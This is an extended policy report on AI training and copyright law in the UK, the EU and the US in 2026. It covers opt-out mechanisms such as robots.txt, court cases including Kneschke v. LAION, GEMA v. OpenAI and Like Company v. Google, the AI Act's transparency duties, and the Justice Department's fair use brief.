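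Some respondents suggested a compromise in which developers would publish a general list of their datasets and give more detail to copyright owners who asked about their own works, much as people in the UK can already ask companies for the personal data held about them. Developers would not have to publish a catalogue of billions of items. The arrangement would resemble California's AB 2013 combined with the TRAIN Act proposed in Congress. The government did not commit to imposing this or any other legal duty.

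Some rights holders wanted developers to meet British copyright standards before offering a model in the UK, wherever they had trained it. That would have closed the gap that caused Getty's claim to fail. The UK government feared that some companies would delay their models, remove features or leave the country altogether. That would hurt British start-ups that build on those models, and their customers. The risk is real because Britain is a much smaller market than the United States or the EU. But without such a rule, large developers can keep avoiding the licence requirement by training abroad.

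The government also left open the possibility of a narrower exception for scientific research, including commercial research, or for public-interest uses such as detecting harmful content online. A drug company could then analyse journal articles it had lawfully obtained, but the maker of a song generator could not use the exception to train it on music. Creators would lose much less than under the original plan, though much would depend on the details, because a general-purpose chatbot can both help a chemist and write a novel.

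A few respondents preferred a levy, which would work much like a compulsory licence. India published a similar proposal in December 2025.

### The missing economic evidence

The government had promised to adopt the opt-out only if it was confident that the plan would meet its aims. The impact assessment did not provide that confidence. In the accompanying report, the government described the evidence on how copyright affects AI development in the UK as "limited and uncertain".

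Nobody could show that an exception would attract much investment. Developers also consider energy costs, computing facilities and other regulations when they choose where to train their models. OpenAI argued that companies need legal certainty before they invest billions of pounds, but the government could not tell from that argument how much investment a particular exception would bring. It was also unclear how far the wider economy would benefit from extra investment, or how copyright affects businesses that only use AI.

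The cost to creators was just as uncertain. If developers trained in the United States anyway, British copyright owners might lose little in licence fees from a British exception. But if American courts restricted training, the exception could draw developers to Britain and undercut licensing in both countries. The reform's value therefore depended heavily on American lawsuits that were still under way.

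Information about the licensing market was patchy because companies rarely publish the terms of their deals. The Independent Publishers' Guild reported that 39 percent of its members either had licensed content to AI companies or were in active discussions, but the figure does not separate the two groups. The Association of Independent Music said very few smaller developers had approached independent labels. The Publishers Association cited an estimate that developers spend 0.1 percent of their budgets on licences.

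This lack of evidence weakens both sides' claims. Developers had not shown that an exception would make Britain richer, and creators had not shown how much it would cost them. Keeping the existing law was a reasonable response, since an exception would be hard to reverse once companies had trained on the works.

### From March to December 2026

The government made little visible progress on the questions it had postponed. In a petition to Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*, Edward Phelan asked for a legal duty to disclose training data in enough detail for creators to identify their works. The petition gained more than 10,000 signatures, and the government replied on 27 August that it would look at best practice as part of a review of how creators control their work online.

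By October, after a reorganisation of government departments, it was unclear which minister was responsible for AI and copyright. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons committee on culture and digital policy, asked the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, who was in charge in a letter dated 13 October (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She noted that the government had not yet said what regulation it intended. A consultation on digital replicas, planned for the summer, had not begun. She also asked when the review of creators' control would appear and what the government was doing to support collective licensing for smaller creators.

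The delay on digital replicas particularly affects actors. British law protects recordings of a performance but gives people no general right over their voice or face, so it has no equivalent of Tennessee's ELVIS Act. The actors' union Equity (2026) called on the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, to introduce "personality rights". The MP Chi Onwurah, in *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, proposed a bill to ban digital copies of people made without their explicit consent. She planned to present it on 9 September under a procedure that gives backbenchers a short speech but rarely produces a law. The bill's definition also covered the profiles that technology companies build to predict people's behaviour, so it reached far beyond fake performances.

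At the end of November, Equity published an open letter asking for the same right. According to Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* (2026), Judi Dench, Ian McKellen and Cate Blanchett signed it, and Blanchett had also supported the American campaign in January. The letter had more than 6,000 signatories, according to Bryant's *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government* (2026).

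Australia's government ruled out a mining exception in October 2025, but a year later IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) described a leaked Australian plan similar to the opt-out proposal Britain had dropped. The British government could also return to the idea.

### How Britain compares with the campaign's demands

British copyright owners have more legal protection than Americans on licensing and the right to refuse. But a writer who has signed away her copyright may still have no say, as in the United States.

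The UK requires less disclosure than California, where AB 2013 makes developers publish a general summary of their training data. British copyright owners may still benefit from foreign disclosure rules, because a developer usually publishes one description of its data that anyone can read.

Enforcement is also weaker because British law has no statutory damages. Courts normally award owners roughly what they lost, which may be no more than the price of a licence, although they can award more when the infringement is flagrant. A developer that trains without permission and gets caught might therefore pay little more than it would have paid for a licence. Owners do not have to register their works, which helps photographers and illustrators, but the likely award may not cover the cost of suing.

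A British novelist whose book was on the Anthropic settlement list could claim a share only because her publisher had registered the book in the United States, and the British licence requirement did not help her claim.

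## The European Union's opt-out and disclosure rules

The opt-out plan that Britain dropped in March 2026 closely resembled existing EU law. Since June 2021, EU countries have had to let companies copy works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved the right. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to respect these reservations and publish a summary of their training data. Owners struggle to attach a reservation to a work that other people can repost. The EU's highest court has not ruled on whether the text and data mining rule covers AI training.

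### The two mining exceptions

The 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data "in order to generate information", such as patterns, trends and correlations.

For scientific research, Article 3 lets universities, other research organisations, libraries and museums mine anything they can lawfully access. Owners cannot opt out, and a contract that forbids the mining is unenforceable. A university may work with a company under Article 3 unless the company has decisive influence over the university and gets preferential access to the results.

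Article 4 covers mining by everyone else, for any purpose, including profit. Its two main conditions are that the developer has lawful access to the work and that the owner has not reserved the right to mine it. For works on the open web, the directive gives "machine-readable means" as the appropriate way to reserve that right. Once an owner has reserved it, a developer needs permission, as the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) confirms.

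Article 4 also lets a developer keep its copies only as long as text and data mining requires. Anthropic's permanent library would have been hard to defend under that limit, even without the piracy.

Verfassungsblog (2025) contrasts these specific exceptions with the general fair use defence in the United States. The European rule should be easier to apply, because a developer can check for a reservation before copying, while an American developer may wait years for a court to weigh the four fair use factors.

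Legislators agreed on the directive more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, so it was unclear whether "mining" included training a generative model. Such a model can use word patterns from novels to produce competing novels, whereas a linguist who counts those patterns is only extracting information about the books. But the definition of mining is broad, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect reservations under Article 4, which would make little sense if Article 4 did not apply to training.

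### How an owner makes a reservation

The most common way to opt out is robots.txt. One line of the file names a crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, and the lines below it list the pages that the crawler should leave alone. A crawler that the file does not cover may take everything, so the owner has to add new crawlers as they appear. A site can also block Google-Extended, which is a label rather than a separate crawler, to refuse Google permission to train its Gemini models on the site's pages. Google's search engine can still list those pages.

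Owners can also write a refusal into a site's terms of use, though a crawler may not be able to interpret it. Photographers can put one in the image file, because the standard metadata format for press photos has included a field for data mining since 2023.

Really Simple Licensing, a standard launched in 2025, lets a site link its robots.txt file to licence terms, including a price. Sites can therefore offer a licence instead of just refusing access, but developers can decline it. Registries list works instead of web addresses. The start-up Spawning built one for artists, and Stability AI agreed to honour it for a version of its image generator. A registry protects only the works that owners have entered, and only if developers check it.

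In October 2026, several AI companies backed a simpler version of robots.txt. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a draft, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The draft proposes an entry that applies to a purpose, such as AI training, instead of to a named crawler. An illustrator could then refuse all participating companies with two lines.

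Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, reports that Anthropic has begun supporting the signal and that Google will follow in 2027. Microsoft also supports it, but Meta has not committed. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI promises support "in the coming months" and calls the effort voluntary. The IETF has not approved the draft. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, complains that the companies' announcements left out important context about the standards process, which had been under way for nearly two years.

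Publishers' representatives had two further objections, according to Abu-Fadel. Alex Springer of the publishers' coalition SPUR reads the draft as treating training as permitted unless a site objects. Article 4 already makes that the rule, though not in Britain. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which sells advertising for independent websites, called the signal "window dressing" because the companies had not promised to stop buying data from other scrapers or using Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. Bannister's objection is the more serious one, because a refusal that applies only to a company's own crawler does little if the company can get the same page from someone else.

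The draft covers training but not "grounding", the companies' term for fetching articles to answer a user's question. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google will also apply the signal to grounding in Gemini. Microsoft will offer a separate choice, but warns that sites refusing grounding may become less visible in its AI products.

### How a repost removes the refusal

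Suppose an illustrator publishes a drawing on her website. She blocks AI crawlers in robots.txt, forbids mining in her terms of use and fills in the metadata field. A fan then copies the drawing to a blog without asking her.

| Refusal | Where it is | What happens after the repost |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Her own website | The blog has its own file, which may let every crawler in |
| Terms of use | Her own website | The blog has different terms |
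| Metadata | Inside the image file | Lost if the fan takes a screenshot or the blog's software strips it |
| Registry entry | An outside database | Still works, if the developer checks and the software recognises the copy |

The directive does not specify whether her reservation covers copies on other sites. She could argue that it applies to the drawing wherever it appears. A developer would reply that it cannot respect a notice its crawler never encountered. She might also argue that a copy posted without permission is not lawfully accessible. That argument is strong against a pirate library, but a crawler has no obvious way to detect that a drawing on an ordinary blog was posted without permission.

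### How many sites refuse, and whether crawlers obey

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited 14,000 web domains whose text appears in common AI training sets. By 2024, robots.txt files restricted about 5 percent of the text in C4, a widely used collection, and 28 percent of the text from the most important and actively maintained sources. Sites' terms of use restricted 45 percent of the collection. Much of the text was therefore restricted by terms of use but not by robots.txt, and whether its owners have validly opted out may depend on whether courts treat terms written in ordinary language as machine-readable.

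Compliance with robots.txt is harder to measure. In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, Kim and colleagues (2025) recorded the behaviour of 130 self-identified bots on their university's websites over 40 days. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter instructions, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. The study covers one institution and cannot show what the bots' owners did with the pages. Bots that hide their identity may well comply less.

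Newer data on how often AI crawlers request robots.txt does not show whether they obey it. The analytics firm ScalePost tracked more than 50 publisher properties and counted about a billion requests in 30 days from the crawlers of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Only 0.15 percent were for robots.txt, Abu-Fadel reports. That is about 1.5 million requests, or an average of up to 1,000 a day for each property, and a crawler needs to read the file only occasionally to follow it.

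None of these measurements shows whether a work whose rights were reserved ended up in a training set, which is what matters most to its owner. Only the developer's records could show that.

### The LAION case and ordinary language

The main European litigation over what counts as machine-readable concerns a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke. LAION, a German non-profit that compiles open datasets for AI training, downloaded it from a stock agency's website, according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*. The agency's terms forbade visitors to use "automated programs" for downloading. LAION used a trained model to check whether the picture matched its caption, according to Open Future's *LAION Round 2*.

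The Hamburg District Court dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024 under the research exception, which nobody can opt out of. The court also suggested that the agency's terms might count as a machine-readable refusal, because language models can now understand ordinary sentences. Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION* notes that on this view, a refusal would not have to mention text and data mining.

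The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg upheld the result on 10 December 2025. *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* records that the court agreed LAION could rely on the research exception as a non-commercial association that does AI research. But the court disagreed about the terms of use. heise online's *AI Training* reports that the judges thought a plain-language refusal was not enough. An owner has to provide a machine-readable reservation, and the company that mines the work has to prove that it complied. Open Future describes the court's standard as "machine-actionable", meaning that software must be able to act on the refusal as well as process the words.

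The stricter standard is reasonable for a small research group that collects millions of pages, since using a language model to interpret every site's terms would be expensive and produce errors. It is less convincing for a company that markets its chatbot as able to read contracts. The law may need to consider when the developer collected the data, because crawlers can do more in 2026 than they could in 2021.

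The ruling also concerns how LAION built a dataset, not how a company trained on it. LAION's best-known datasets contain links and captions, so a developer that wants the pictures has to download them. Those copies need their own legal basis, and a commercial developer would have to rely on Article 4 and respect any valid opt-out. Research groups can't simply pass their exception on to companies. As of July 2026, the case was pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

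### GEMA v. OpenAI

The Hamburg courts considered copies that a developer makes before training, while a court in Munich considered what remains in the model afterwards. GEMA, the German collecting society for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics in response to simple requests.

On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich I largely ruled for GEMA. The court found that the models behind ChatGPT, versions 4 and 4o, contained the lyrics, and held that memorising them counted as copying, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. It held that the chatbot's answers also infringed copyright, and ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) adds that GEMA won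 its claims for information and damages but lost a personality rights claim over altered lyrics that ChatGPT had attributed to the songwriters.

Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025) explains why OpenAI could not rely on the mining exception. The court accepted that the exception could cover copies a developer makes to assemble and analyse a dataset. But a model that stores a whole lyric keeps the work itself, not just information about it, and that copy does not contribute to the analysis. An owner who never opted out can therefore still win if the model has memorised her work.

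Headlines overstated the conflict between the ruling and Getty's defeat in London a week earlier. Getty had no evidence that the model stored its pictures, while GEMA could present lyrics that ChatGPT had produced.

The Munich ruling will help owners of widely copied text much more than owners of obscure works. Models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, and the words of hit songs appear on hundreds of lyrics sites. The developer of a model that had learned from an obscure novel but could not recite it would have a much better defence. GEMA made clear in a separate case against the music generator Suno that it wanted fees for training as well as for outputs, the European Audiovisual Observatory reported after the OpenAI ruling.

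The judgment is not final. OpenAI's case was pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich by June 2026.

### Like Company v. Google

In the most important European case, Like Company, a small publisher that runs Hungarian news portals, sued Google over the chatbot Gemini. It alleged that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles and that the chatbot had reproduced them for users between June 2023 and May 2024. In April 2025, a Budapest court put four questions to the EU Court of Justice, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. The EU court's Grand Chamber, which hears its most important cases, held a hearing on 10 March 2026, according to Google's law firm, Hengeler Mueller.

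At the hearing, a judge asked whether Google accepted that its models might memorise text. Google's lawyer acknowledged that memorisation could not be completely ruled out in a statistical system, but said there was no evidence that Gemini had reproduced particular articles, Hong reported for Courthouse News.

On 3 November, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar (2026) recommended in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* that the court decline to answer the two questions about training. The judges often follow an advocate general's independent advice but do not have to. Szpunar found nothing to support the claim that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. EU law's special right for press publishers also covers only online uses of their articles, and he did not think training was one.

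He nevertheless gave a view that favours developers. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, reports Szpunar's conclusion that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works. He first considered whether training conflicts with the normal exploitation of works or unreasonably harms their owners, since international copyright law allows no exception to do either. He warned that some of his views on these hypothetical questions were provisional.

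*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the conditions the Advocate General attached. Developers must not collect works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get around technical barriers. They must also respect machine-readable refusals. He regarded robots.txt as a common way to refuse and also accepted Google-Extended. Terms of use could suffice if current crawlers can reliably understand them. This is a sensible compromise between the two Hamburg courts because the standard would rise as the software improves. But someone would have to decide what counts as reliable, and owners could not tell in advance whether their terms were good enough.

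The opinion gives publishers more protection against chatbots that fetch articles. An answer may repeat the facts in an article, because publishers have no exclusive right to facts. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the publisher's right can apply if the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for instance by bypassing a paywall. It can also apply if the answer recognisably reuses so much of the article's wording that readers no longer need the original. The provider is responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model or if the provider has not taken credible, effective measures to prevent it.

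A chatbot could therefore take a newspaper's exclusive story, rewrite it in different words and keep the readers, unless it had bypassed a barrier to get the story. That could hurt a publisher more than copying a few sentences would. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counted 34 assumptions about markets in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The most important is that publishers can bargain with AI companies, and he says no competition authority has found that they can. Microsoft's warning about visibility supports him, since a newspaper that needs readers to find it cannot easily refuse.

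In the *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, copyright scholars feared that a rash decision would push Europe towards a licensing economy in which foreign multinationals supply AI as a service, while creators' consent and the distribution of revenue remain unresolved. The concern about consent is well founded, because the directive lets the owner of the rights make the reservation, and the owner may not be the author.

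The judges were still deliberating in late November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. If they follow the advice and don't answer the training questions, national courts will continue to disagree on them until another case arrives.

### The AI Act's two copyright duties

Copyright law leaves an owner to discover and sue a developer that ignored her refusal. The AI Act adds a regulator. It applies to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can perform many different tasks. Article 53 gives their developers two duties concerning copyright:

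- They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4.
- They must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they trained the model on.

Developers who release their models as open source are exempt from some of the Act's other duties but not from these.

A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the Act. Developers who sign its copyright chapter promise to use crawlers that obey robots.txt and any later version of it that the IETF shows to be workable. They also promise to follow other suitable machine-readable signals, exclude well-known piracy sites, reduce the risk of infringing outputs and deal with complaints. Meta said it would not sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Both must still obey the Act, but the European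 Commission cannot hold them to the copyright chapter's more specific promises.

The official template for summaries followed two weeks later. Developers must describe their public and private datasets and list all large public ones. For scraped material, they must name their crawlers, give the collection period, describe the kinds of content and list the top 10 percent of the domains they scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

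This is much more detailed than the summaries developers have published in California. If a large developer scraped five million domains, it would have to name 500,000 of them. But the list favours big sites. It might show that a crawler had visited the platform hosting the fan's blog, while the illustrator's website would probably be among the 4.5 million domains left out. She would not learn in either case whether the developer had taken her drawing. The European Commission recommends that developers answer owners' questions about works on particular domains, but does not require it.

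The duties take effect in stages:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin for newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office, part of the Commission, gains the power to enforce them |
| 2 August 2027 | Developers must comply for models released before August 2025 |

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act, mainly to delay the rules on high-risk systems such as hiring software. The proposal did not change the dates for these copyright duties, and in a 2026 reply to Parliament the Commission said enforcement would still start in August 2026.

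Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wolters Kluwer. The regulator can also withdraw a model from the European market. Copyright owners receive none of the fine, but they benefit if the threat makes developers check who has opted out. This deterrent could matter more to an illustrator than the right to sue, because she would not have to pay for the investigation.

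### What Parliament asked for

The European Parliament thought these rules were insufficient. On the day of the *Like Company* hearing, it voted 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, to adopt a resolution drafted by the German conservative Axel Voss. The resolution is a request, because only the Commission can normally propose EU legislation.

The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) describes current opt-outs as often impractical. Parliament suggested that the EU Intellectual Property Office, an agency that registers trademarks and designs, manage a central list of refusals in a few standard formats. Earlier refusals would remain valid. Parliament did not ask the EU to replace the opt-out with a general licence requirement for training. It wanted developers to get owners' express consent for other uses, such as fetching articles to answer questions.

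Parliament also wanted developers to provide an itemised list of every protected work they had used. If a developer did not fully meet its transparency duties, courts would presume that it had used a copyright owner's work unless the developer proved otherwise. A developer that lost such a case would pay the owner's reasonable legal costs. Few large developers could produce a complete itemised list, so almost all might face the presumption.

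The presumption would greatly shift bargaining power toward owners, but not every owner would win. As with the TRAIN Act's presumption, establishing that a developer used a work would not prove infringement. The presumption would help most where the owner had validly reserved their rights or the developer had used pirated copies.

Parliament's most ambitious demand was to apply EU copyright law to any model on the European market, wherever it was trained, and to exclude models that did not comply. The AI Act's preamble already describes the duty to respect opt-outs in a similar way, as applying regardless of where training takes place. The EU's threat to exclude models is more credible than Britain's would have been because the EU market is much larger, but European customers could still lose access to some models.

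Parliament encouraged voluntary collective licensing in each creative sector and insisted that owners remain free to refuse. It also asked the Commission to look for a way to pay owners for past uses. It opposed a flat-fee global licence for developers, which would have been simple for them but would have paid owners without letting them negotiate.

Meta paid for one of the more detailed defences of the existing opt-out. In *The Battle for Data*, Biga (2026) argues that requiring a licence for every work would obstruct AI development, and criticises a presumption of use like the one Parliament proposed. He prefers an opt-out with standard machine-readable reservations, though he thinks an exception with no opt-out would produce larger economic gains. He notes that copyright would still protect owners against infringing outputs, but this does not help owners whose work a model never reproduces.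 He also acknowledges that easier access for developers means smaller direct benefits for owners.

### What the Commission has done

In its 2026 reply to Parliament, the European Commission said it was preparing to review the 2019 directive, including the effect of the mining exceptions, and would consider new measures on licensing and enforcement. It promised to explore "complementary mechanisms" to help copyright owners get information, but did not commit to an itemised list or a presumption of use. It did not respond to the demand that EU copyright law apply to training abroad.

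The Commission's most practical work is trying to get developers and owners to agree on a set of machine-readable opt-out methods that developers should recognise. Before the LAION case was first decided, Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Machine readable or not* (2024) had warned that the opt-out was "bound to fail" without generally accepted standards. Owners need to know which form of opt-out will work, and developers need opt-outs that software can process in large numbers.

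The Commission was also finishing a study of a registry that would use digital fingerprints. One simple fingerprinting method shrinks a picture to an eight-by-eight grid of grey squares and records whether each square is lighter or darker than the average. This gives a string of 64 ones and zeros that stays almost the same when somebody resizes the picture or saves it in another format. A developer could compute the string for every picture it collects and discard those that match a registered refusal. Heavy cropping can defeat this method, and better ones cost more to run.

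A fingerprint registry could protect the illustrator's drawing on the fan's blog, which her other opt-outs don't reliably do, but she would have to register it. The Commission describes the registry as a complement to other methods, partly because the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, bars countries from requiring foreign authors to register their works to enjoy copyright. The registry would not add protection for artists who have never heard of it.

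## The Justice Department's brief and the 2026 fair use cases

European law gives copyright owners a way to refuse the use of their work for AI training. In the United States, their right to refuse depends on fair use, and in late 2026 federal courts were still deciding how that doctrine applies to AI training. On 1 September the Justice Department told a judge in Manhattan that training language models on copyrighted text is fair use. Four weeks later an appeals court rejected a fair use defence in the first American appellate ruling on AI training, though that case concerned a legal search tool, not a chatbot.

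### The suits against OpenAI

The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 about a dozen similar cases went to a single judge, Sidney Stein (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of copying their works for training, partly from pirated sources, and of producing outputs that also infringe. OpenAI denies that its outputs infringe and defends the training as fair use.

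Publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). At the usual statutory minimum of $750 a work, damages would come to $8.1 billion, more than five times the Anthropic settlement. The real figure could be much lower, because only works registered in time qualify for statutory damages and a court may count a whole newspaper issue as one work.

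In September both sides asked Stein to decide the main questions without a trial. The last briefs were due on 6 November, with oral argument to follow, according to *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus* (Albanese, 2026). Stein had not ruled on fair use when Hendrix wrote on 11 November, and later that month Giella still described the question as open in the federal courts.

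### Why the government took part

The United States is not a party to these suits, but a federal statute lets the Justice Department send lawyers into any pending case to look after the national interest. The department used that power to file a statement of interest. In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, the law professor Matthew Sag (2026) compares the statement to an amicus brief, which is a submission from an outsider, except that the government does not need the court's permission to file. He says the judge is free to ignore it.

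The department's first argument, in the text published as The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), concerns national security. It says that AI can help to analyse intelligence and choose military targets, and that foreign adversaries want the same abilities, so legal rules that make AI much harder to develop in America would help those adversaries.

This explains why the government cares about the case but does not show that training is fair use. A judge could accept all of it and still think developers should pay for text, as they pay for chips and electricity.

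The department also limited its brief to written works. Musicians and illustrators have reason to worry about the brief, but a case about a song generator would involve different facts, so a court could not simply apply the same reasoning.

### Separating training from output

The department divided the development of a chatbot into three stages, collecting text, training the model and answering users, and addressed only the training.

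It had good authority for doing so. In 2015 the federal appeals court for New York, the Second Circuit, approved Google's scanning of millions of books. The court separately considered the search function, the snippets users could read, and the digital copies that went to libraries. Stein must follow the Second Circuit's decisions, but not the two San Francisco rulings of 2025.

Separating training from outputs helps OpenAI because an infringing output would not make the training itself unlawful. The *Times* alleges that OpenAI's models can reproduce portions of its articles. The department called such outputs anomalous and argued that a "tiny sliver" of them could not justify a remedy that shut down training. It accepted that an output that reconstructs an article might infringe.

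The plaintiffs' best reply is that OpenAI trains chatbots on copied articles in order to sell answers, so it seems artificial to judge the copying without considering how the answers affect publishers. Judge Chhabria reasoned this way about Meta in 2025. The department accused him of treating two separate uses, the training and the output, as one.

The brief does not defend how OpenAI obtained its text. Anthropic won on training and still paid $1.5 billion over pirated books, so OpenAI could persuade Stein on everything the department argued and still be liable for how it collected the text. This gap in the brief is the most useful one for the campaign's demand for enforcement.

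### Is training transformative?

The department argued that OpenAI's copying has a new purpose. Newspaper articles inform or entertain readers, while OpenAI uses its copies to teach a model the statistical patterns of written language. The department cited Judge Alsup's description of training as "spectacularly" transformative and quoted Judge Chhabria's agreement. It gave OpenAI's commercial motive little weight because courts care less about profit when a use is highly transformative.

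The department's main Supreme Court precedent was *Google v. Oracle* (2021). Google had copied about 11,500 lines of code from the Java programming platform so that programmers could write apps for Android phones using commands they already knew. The Court held that this was fair use, partly because it helped people create new programs. But Google took only 0.4 percent of the Java interface code, while OpenAI copies whole articles. The department addressed this difference by citing the Google Books case, in which Google had also copied entire works. The court there gave more weight to how much of a book the public could read than to how much Google had scanned.

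Sag broadly agrees. Courts accepted much the same argument for search engines and plagiarism detectors, which copy text to analyse it and do not normally pass the author's expression on to the public. He calls this "non-expressive use". The precedents help OpenAI, but its models can generate text that competes with the works they copied, which plagiarism detectors do not do.

News organisations told Stein in October that the technology companies envisage a world where they can freely copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. That fairly describes the rule OpenAI wants for training, but whether it is alarming depends on what readers can then get from the chatbot.

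The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither side. It told Stein that the training was probably fair use but that ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers probably was not. This fits the department's distinction between training and output, since fetching happens at the output stage. The foundation's position would help newspapers whose readers want today's news, but not a novelist whose book was used to train a model years ago.

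### The attack on market dilution

The department was most critical of market dilution, the theory that a flood of competing AI works can cause harm. It called Chhabria's treatment of the subject "deeply flawed" and pointed out that he had developed it without proper briefing from the parties.

It argued first that training alone does not show the public anything, so it cannot take readers away from anyone, and that any later surge in AI books results from a separate use. Second, it argued that an output counts as harmful only if it substantially resembles something the plaintiff wrote. Copyright does not protect a genre, so a romance novelist has no legal claim just because more romance novels appear.

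To illustrate the danger, the department recalled that the young Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. It argued that Chhabria's logic would have made her liable to Hemingway whenever she published anything. The example is a poor account of Chhabria's theory, which depends on scale, because one essayist could not have flooded the market for Hemingway.

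The department's argument from precedent was stronger. In the Google Books case, the Second Circuit asked whether the copying gave the public a significant substitute for the book, and it discounted sales lost because readers learned a fact from Google's search tool. A judge in New York needs a reason to depart from that approach. The plaintiffs can offer one, because the tool didn't write books and the court had no reason to consider the effect of large numbers of machine-written ones.

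Sag finds this part of the brief persuasive. The department relied on an article by the law professor Edward Lee, who runs the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The blog summarised the filing on the night it appeared.

Two other parts of the argument are weaker. The department excluded outputs when it assessed the harms of training, but counted them among the benefits. It praised language models for helping people write stories, songs and film scripts, and argued that these benefits, which come from the models' output, outweighed any competitive harm. If Stein may consider the scripts that a model helps someone write, it is hard to see why he must ignore the scriptwriters who lose work.

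The department also said any larger change to copyright was a policy question for "the People and their elected representatives". In March the White House had advised Congress not to interfere with the courts' decision on training. If the courts and Congress both followed the administration's advice, neither would consider whether dilution deserves a remedy.

The plaintiffs have a more immediate problem with evidence. In October Stein struck out a study suggesting that AI books were displacing human-written ones, Albanese reports. OpenAI had argued that the study's author failed to disclose a conflict over funding. The author denies the conflict, but the plaintiffs did not oppose OpenAI's request to exclude the study. The authors suing Meta lost in 2025 because they had no evidence of market dilution, so losing the study could hurt the plaintiffs even if Stein accepts the dilution theory.

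### Would paid licences handicap American companies?

Finally, the department warned that if training required licences, only the largest technology companies might be able to afford them, and most of the fees would go to "old mainstream media companies" because they have published so much. It said American developers would also be at a disadvantage against competitors in countries that do not consistently respect US intellectual property.

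The point about foreign competitors has some merit, because an American licence requirement would not apply to a model trained in China. How much this matters depends on the price of the licences, and the department gave no figure.

The worry about small developers also depends on the price of a licence. Collecting societies charge a bar less than a stadium for the same songs, and a licence for training data could likewise cost a start-up less than it costs OpenAI. The complaint about old mainstream media companies does not fit all the plaintiffs. The department said its legal arguments applied equally to book authors, but novelists are not media companies.

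In a footnote, the department took no position on whether licensing would be financially or logistically feasible. Critics on both sides objected to this. Vivek Shah, chief executive of the publisher Ziff Davis, called the argument muddled, according to *Scoop*, an Axios report (Fischer and Flynn, 2026). Shah is partly right, because it is difficult to judge how harmful a licensing system would be without asking whether it could work. But the department's position is not contradictory, since a workable system could still slow developers down.

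Sag thought the department had conceded too much. Licensing can handle millions of works, as it does for songs, but he argued that it "simply won't scale into the billions". He said the deals that make headlines cover a tiny fraction of the text that leading models need.

Publishers replied that fair use should not replace licensing where licensing is "practical, beneficial, and commercially reasonable". That test might support requiring a licence for a newspaper archive but not for forum posts. The Creative Artists Agency and the Human Consent Foundation, joined by Cate Blanchett, also told Stein in a brief that training licences are workable. They said they were not advocating any outcome, though Hendrix notes that their argument favours the plaintiffs.

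The department pointed out that publishers can sell access to live, paywalled and private material whatever the courts decide. That is little help to illustrators, most of whom have already posted their pictures where crawlers can find them.

### From the March framework to the September brief

In both March and September, the administration maintained that training on copyrighted material is lawful. In March it told Congress to leave the question to the courts, and in September it urged a court to adopt its view. The two positions are technically consistent, since the framework did not commit the government to staying neutral in court. But creators who had taken comfort from the framework now had the government arguing against them.

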